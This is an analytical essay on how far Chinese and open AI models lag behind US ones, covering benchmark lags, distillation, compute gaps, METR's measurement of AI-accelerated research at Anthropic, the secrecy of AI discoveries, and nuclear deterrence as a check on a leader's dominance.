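Newspapers more often report the gap as a percentage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives the 2026 edition's figure as 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence, using other tests, put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

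These percentages are a poor measure of the lead in time or even in quality. The 2025 figures compared ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Its ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. If the leader has 1,500 points, a follower 2.7 percent lower is about 40 points behind, and people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave that 56 percent unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6 percent.

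Abiri cites the shrinking percentage to argue that a lead in AI fades within months, so a government gains little by giving up safety rules to get one. The lags in months only partly support this, because American developers have lost each particular advantage within about a year but have kept the country ahead by releasing better models. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up".

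### The lag from 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind US models, according to Epoch AI, and the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked through problems step by step before answering. On several tests it reached levels that OpenAI's first such model, o1-preview, had reached 4.3 months earlier.

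Analysts disagree about what has happened since. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown. yaroslavvb finds that the gap fell from 9.8 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point. The 9.8-month figure is for DeepSeek V3, an older type of model that came out less than a month before R1. Starting from V3 makes a downward trend likely, while starting from R1 makes an upward one almost inevitable.

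*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the period into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, so the time roughly halved with each era. However, three points are weak evidence of a trend, and the third is doubtful because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests and open models took six months to match it.

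The measured lead has been steadier in tests of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after the Anthropic model it matched, and published the weights in November. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

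These estimates show that the lag fell from more than a year in early 2024 to roughly half a year by 2025. Different tests show no consistent trend after that. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, but they were already about that far behind on private tests.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The best models have improved by 14 index points a year since September 2024, while models that do not reason step by step have improved by 6. Seven months of progress is about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

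### Models held back, and models made cheaper

Researchers usually measure the lead from the day a company releases a model, but the company may have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Counting from the end of training lengthens the 14-month lag behind GPT-4 to 21 months. They estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos 114 days before it released its Fable model in 2026. Chinese developers also need time between training and release, so the true correction is smaller than these delays. Epoch AI says its own figures may be too low because some American models never reach the public.

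The lag also shrinks when leaders work on lowering prices instead of improving ability. After GPT-4, OpenAI put much of its effort into versions that were cheaper and faster but not much smarter. Chinese and open developers caught up with its scores during that time, although OpenAI was making progress that the scores did not measure.

Followers also have a cost advantage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. A business that needs only last year's level of ability loses little by using a model that is six months behind. China may therefore be closer to the United States in how widely its models are used than in how good they are.

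Good test scores can make a follower seem closer to the leader on difficult work than it is. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, scored above Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they preferred Fable for their own work. When British and American officials tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

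### How followers keep up

The leading American companies have far more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Followers therefore have to get more out of each chip, and some do. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-5, and came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months later.

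Published research and news that something works save followers many failed experiments, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for Soviet physicists. Working from limited information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs. American companies can learn from China in both ways. They read Chinese papers and can study open models, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

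Open weights help followers keep up with the best among them. Once one developer publishes a good model, the others can examine, modify or build on it.

Distillation, in which a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones, helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, though about 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability.

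Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The House committee attributes much of the apparent progress to it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit greater efficiency. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

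Distillation has limits. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a science test. Of the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 62 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent. A follower also can't distil a model that its developer keeps private, and it still has to train its own model on problems by trial and error.

Even a follower that learned exactly how a leading model was made on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a new model. The shortest lag Epoch AI has measured between China and the United States is four months, so at their best Chinese developers have come close to that minimum.

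### How many months a tenfold gap in computing is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the followers' methods make up for. If the leaders' software becomes twice as efficient every six months, the rate Sytsma started from, and their computing power also doubles every six months, then the product of the two doubles every three months. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so a developer with equally good software and a tenth of the computing power would be ten months behind.

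The lag on private tests is about that long, and the lag on public tests is about half as long. This is probably both because followers use their computing power better than the leaders do, thanks partly to distillation, and because their public scores overstate how good their models are.

Epoch AI guesses that the gap in computing power had not changed much by April 2026, which would explain why the lag had not changed much either. It thinks China is unlikely to close much of the gap in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips at home. Tang Jie of Zhipu has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

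### Near-ties between American companies

The leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. In late April 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored within about 3 points of each other on Epoch AI's index, and their error ranges overlapped. A gap of that size represents less than three months of progress.

Some of their releases have fallen on the same day. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The models scored 155.3 and 155.9 respectively on Epoch AI's index. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which calculations are inherently hard that had been open since the late 1970s. Neither company was publicly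 ahead for even a day in either case, but this doesn't prove that both finished at the same time, since a company with a completed model or proof can publish as soon as a rival does.

### Comparison with earlier leads

The American lead in AI is a matter of months, shorter than almost any other lead between great powers. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, and China's fighter engines were decades behind. The leads closest in length were in satellites, where the United States launched its first less than four months after Sputnik, and in hydrogen bombs, where the Soviet Union was nine months behind by Brow's count.

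AI also improves much faster than bombs or engines did, so a lead of the same number of months is a larger technical gap. The table divides each lag by the time the leader's technology took to double. Doubling is measured by performance for the price or transistor count for computers and chips, and by software efficiency for AI.

| Follower | Lag | Doubling time | Doublings behind |
|---|---|---|---|
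| Soviet mainframes, 1970s and 1980s | 7 to 12 years | 2 years | 3.5 to 6 |
| China's SMIC in chipmaking, 2025 | about 5 years | 2 years | 2.5 |
| Chinese and open AI models, 2026 | 4 to 10 months | 6 months | 0.7 to 1.7 |

If growth in computing power also counts, the doubling time for AI falls to three months and the lag becomes 1.3 to 3.3 doublings. By that measure, Chinese AI developers are about as far behind as Chinese chipmakers, although their lag in calendar time is much shorter. The AI developers are still closer to the leader than Soviet computer makers were.

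The four years of the atomic monopoly measure how long a lead lasted, whereas a lag of half a year measures how far the follower is behind. The atomic monopoly ended for good in 1949, but the United States has led in AI since at least 2023, about as long as that monopoly lasted.

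## Whether AI-automated research removes what ended earlier leads

At the pace of recent years, a developer six months ahead in AI has about a fourfold advantage in computing power and software efficiency combined. Followers have largely made up for gaps of that size with distillation, published research and cheaper methods. They might not be able to catch up this way if AI did the research and a six-month lead gave a much larger advantage.

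### The argument from a six-month lead

While discussing his Forethought essay with Kokotajlo, Davidson estimated how much more a lead could be worth if research accelerated as it does in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. A six-month lead would mean about a millionfold advantage, which requires a doubling every nine days. Davidson guessed that this might equal having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much more intelligent. The follower could face that gap without falling more than six months behind.

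*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the full argument the dominance doctrine and divides it into three steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so the developer with the best AI improves fastest and a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons and automate factories. Finally, it disarms its rivals or forces them to stop their AI programmes. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its own AI, which many other experts in the survey doubt.

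Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Aschenbrenner compares a lead gained through AI-automated research to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He puts the coalition's technical lead at 20 to 30 years. If AI made military research ten times faster, two or three years would bring as much progress. Kokotajlo equates six months at a hundred times normal speed with a lead of 50 years. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them for years, while a country with 50 years' worth of new designs would still have to build the weapons.

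Anthropic made an early version of the prediction in a 2023 pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues also quote. Anthropic expected companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In October 2026 Moonshot released a model that matched the hacking ability of one Anthropic had released four months earlier. The prediction was about later generations of models, so it could still come true, but it had not by the end of 2026.

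### How much AI has sped up AI research

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to interview about 15 employees and examine internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main result, that progress was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

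*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when it began.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but they also thought those models might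 already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Other figures are much higher because they measure the work of researchers or engineers instead of progress in AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how much code its engineers produce. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must be working to account for METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

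| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Progress on Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| The same, with other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Code per Anthropic engineer per quarter, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times |
| Research work, inferred by Cotra | about 10 times |
| Research work, by Anthropic employees' own estimates | about 12 times |

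The employees' estimates are the weakest evidence. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. The amount of code written is also an imperfect measure of progress, because engineers with AI may write programs that would not have been worth the effort before.

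The main weaknesses of METR's own estimate are that it covers well-specified tasks, which AI does best, and that outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it. The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

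### Whether computing power and experiments limit the speed-up

Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves through both software and computing power. If the two contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. She assumes that research work and experiments matter about equally:

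software progress ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

By one estimate, tripling software progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much research work. The full range is four to nine times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. A further adjustment raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and a faster lab uses them up sooner.

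The same formula suggests that, if chips were scarce, AI that did a hundred times as much research work would speed up software progress only tenfold. The limit would be stricter if some experiments were indispensable, because beyond a certain point extra thinking would add nothing. Linch (2026) makes a similar point about Los Alamos in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories, so physicists who thought twice as fast would not have had a bomb in half the time.

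So far there is little sign of a hard limit on the acceleration of AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz and Cotra both note that a simple extrapolation leads to fully automated research or superintelligence within about a year. But a single doubling in the rate of progress is too little evidence to tell whether the speed-up will compound. By Cotra's reasoning, AI has to contribute more each year just to keep progress at twice the old rate.

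A shortage of computing power would slow the leader, but it could also make the lead last longer, because a follower can copy an idea quickly but may need years to build enough chips to use it. China's lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines is the closest historical parallel. If AI research depends mainly on ideas rather than computing power, the leader's advances will be easier to copy, though its lead may also grow faster while it lasts.

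METR's result allows a rough test. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and doubles its speed while the follower continues at the old pace. After a year, the follower will be nine months behind. Most of the acceleration METR measured had happened by October 2026, yet the UK's AI Security Institute found in December that the gap in hacking ability had broadly held. Followers may also have sped up, or the leaders may be holding back their best models. A three-month change is also small compared with how much the tests disagree. If the lag on private tests passed a year during 2027, that would be much stronger evidence that automation favours the leader. An assessment of a Chinese developer as thorough as METR's would show whether that developer's research had sped up too.

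### Whether discoveries stay secret

Anthropic already acts as if secrecy protects its lead. The published assessment omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Anthropic explained that it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

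Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. This suggests developers will publish AI's harmless discoveries and withhold its dangerous ones, which are also the ones a rival government would want most.

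Even so, foreign laboratories learned from the December announcement that a search for weaknesses can succeed and roughly where to look. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and the new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share them. Hiroshima helped Soviet physicists in the same way. The companies could hardly avoid helping rivals, because people had to learn of the danger before they would replace their encryption.

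The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, one laboratory's secrecy would have done little to stop another from finding them soon afterwards. The companies do not seem to count on secrecy lasting long. They noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", and each is moving its systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. That may be ordinary caution, since being late would do serious harm.

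A day before the statement, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Goldwasser published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), in which she warned against assuming that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". She supports care in disclosing dangerous findings but opposes slowing research. The companies cited her article in defence of their research, so she and they disagree little. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it.

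Rediscovery is easier in mathematics than in fields that need mines or factories. The time until someone outside the two companies finds or uses the same weaknesses would directly measure how long an AI discovery stays secret. Outsiders can calculate it only if the companies eventually release the dates.

Theft could matter more in AI than it did in earlier races. In Chinese steel plants, trained engineers proved more valuable in the long run than Soviet machines. If AI does the research, much of the practical knowledge that engineers once carried will be in the model's weights, which a thief can copy. Aschenbrenner warns that a country could start its own intelligence explosion by stealing an automated researcher. It would still need enough chips to run the model but would avoid years of training people.

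Automation could also make it harder for rivals to obtain a laboratory's knowledge, because a laboratory with few human researchers has fewer people to bribe or hire. Kokotajlo and Davidson both expect spying to decline for this reason, though Davidson thinks rivals have learned more from products and publications than from spies. A large theft of model weights, followed by a sudden jump in the thief's own progress, would show that the laboratory had failed to protect its most important secrets.

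### Whether followers can copy faster

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. If Soviet work had sped up equally, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months. If only American research had sped up, the Soviet Union would still have needed four years to build its own bomb, and in that time the United States would have made as much progress as it once made in forty. Real technologies would fall between these extremes because, as the essay argues, faster research does not speed up people and institutions as much.

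Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about which extreme is closer to the truth. Kokotajlo thinks that if one country's research ran a hundred times faster than normal while its rivals' engineers still took products apart at the usual human pace, each product would be obsolete by the time they understood it. Davidson replies that copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues, so AI should speed up copying at least as much.

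Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed partly because Davidson had imagined similar AI on both sides, while Kokotajlo had imagined that only the leader had superintelligence. Once they saw this, Kokotajlo agreed that copying might go nearly a hundred times faster if the follower had equally good AI. But he thinks a follower six months behind during an intelligence explosion would have far worse AI. He estimates that in the *AI 2027* scenario, the leader's AI would speed up research about a hundred times as much as AI from six months earlier would.

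The Soviet copies of IBM computers, which were outdated by the time they arrived, resemble Kokotajlo's version, while Japan's memory-chip makers, who could buy the same tools as their American rivals, resemble Davidson's. If the leader in AI sells access to its best models, a follower could be in Japan's position. If the leader keeps them for itself, the follower could be in the Soviet Union's.

A single AI developer might refuse to sell AI to foreign companies that would use it to copy the developer's own products. Davidson thinks this is less likely if several American developers compete, or if the developer sells to other companies that design the products. In the second case, the developer would lose little if a German customer copied an American customer's products, and the US government would have to step in to stop the sale.

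Tacit knowledge is harder to judge. AI can read every published paper on turbine blades, but someone must still cast the alloy and run the blade until it fails. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects research to speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. A follower might therefore catch up quickly in software but remain years behind in engines and lithography. A close race could also strengthen ASML's position because, as Davidson points out, it could wait six months and deal with the follower if the leader demanded too much. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent leader to get around this by stealing ASML's data, buying the company or paying its suppliers to work for the leader instead.

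China's efforts to build its own EUV machine and fighter engines offer a practical test of whether AI can replace tacit knowledge. If it can, Chinese engineers with good AI should reach each stage much sooner than ASML did with EUV or Pratt & Whitney did with the F119 engine. If they don't, their AI is not yet removing the obstacles that protected earlier leads.

### Abiri's case against a durable lead

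Abiri accepts that countries are competing but denies that a burst of rapid progress will produce a lasting lead. He lists three reasons why people expect one: data centres are expensive, export controls limit rivals' chips, and customers find it costly to switch suppliers. Chinese models got closer to American ones despite large American advantages. In 2024 the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI, compared with $9.3 billion into Chinese AI.

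Abiri explains this partly by falling costs. The price of using AI of a given ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so followers could soon afford what only leaders had been able to buy. Developers also helped followers by releasing about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023 as open source. Researchers carried knowledge with them too, and confidentiality agreements cannot erase their skills. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China. Some knowledge spread without permission, as when Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023 and a hacker stole details of OpenAI's work the same year.

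He concedes, however, that dropping safety rules in order to race might be rational if even one year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect that it would, so his evidence on how fast leads fade cannot settle the argument alone.

His evidence also comes from years when people did most of the research. Lower costs help followers catch up, but they also let the leader run more AI researchers. Fully automated research would also reduce the number of employees who could take knowledge elsewhere. His explanation is strongest for the kind of lead that existed up to 2025. It would be much better supported if followers remained only a few months behind after leaders had automated most of their research.

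### How quickly ability becomes wealth

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will determine how fast this happens. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. They want to know how to speed up these trials, and criticise both those who ignore the delay and those who treat it as permanent. The paper builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), in which Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity and the internet.

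Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that measured progress shows how close AI is to doing research by itself. Most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on these and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. They take self-improving AI seriously enough to plan regular repeats of the experiment. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would help followers.

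Rejected papers do not rule out a large speed-up, because human researchers can choose the questions and judge the results while AI does the rest. METR's findings suggest that this is already happening at Anthropic. The sceptics' argument about institutions is also weaker for an AI company than for hospitals, armies and car factories, because an AI company can adopt its own tools at once and needs no regulator's approval to test a training method.

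Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors. A leader in AI might similarly be far ahead in its laboratories for years before it was much richer than its rivals. The rivals would have that time to catch up, and Davidson thinks they might if the intelligence explosion ended before industry had grown much.

To prevent this, a country with a quarter of the world's industrial capital would have to triple its own, which would match everyone else's combined. To do so within a six-month lead, it would have to double its capital about every four months, even if the others' capital didn't grow. A country or company with 1 percent would have to double its capital more than once a month. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether factories and robots could multiply that fast so soon after an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo thinks there is between a 5 and 50 percent chance that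 superintelligent AI could go from designing tiny self-building machines to making them in under three months.

Even before an intelligence explosion, industrial growth could show whether institutions still hold back the leading country. They would no longer be much of an obstacle if its factory output and stock of robots began doubling in a year or less. If AI kept getting better at research while industry grew at a few percent a year, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about the pace of change.

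### Nuclear deterrence as a limit

Nuclear weapons can deter conquest even when the country that holds them has a poorer economy or weaker AI. In November 2025 Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI cannot give a country complete dominance while its rivals can still answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States still has limited power to coerce Russia over anything Russian leaders consider vital.

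A leading country could try to remove its rival's nuclear threat by destroying all the rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider cyberattacks on communications perhaps the most plausible of these. But a country cannot test a first strike or a cyberattack on its actual target beforehand, so its leaders could never be sure either would work.

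Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar cannot reach far through seawater, the ocean is full of noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, it will destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). Even at 99 percent each, it will fail about one time in ten. Winter-Levy notes that one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

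The defender can also respond cheaply by hiding mobile missile launchers under netting, building decoys, driving the launchers faster or playing recorded submarine noise underwater. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's, so a follower can preserve its deterrent without closing the technology gap, much as air defences offset stealth aircraft.

Aschenbrenner disagrees. He expects superintelligence to find even the quietest submarines and to produce swarms of tiny drones and enough interceptors to stop a retaliatory strike. Winter-Levy accepts that AI may invent methods nobody can foresee, and thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. A very rapid advance could leave a rival's weapons exposed for a time, though the leader would still have to test its new systems, train people to use them and persuade a president to gamble on them.

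The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is the obvious precedent, although the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons then, as Russia and China can now. American leaders held back partly because they did not want to start another war or be seen as aggressors. A future leader might be less restrained, so the precedent is only modestly reassuring.

Deterrence would not stop a leader from becoming much richer than its rivals or claiming resources in space, unless the rivals were willing to risk nuclear war over it. Deterrence might also fail without rivals noticing. They would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, and would have time to respond, but they might not see that its AI had become much better at interpreting the satellite images and intercepted signals the country already had.
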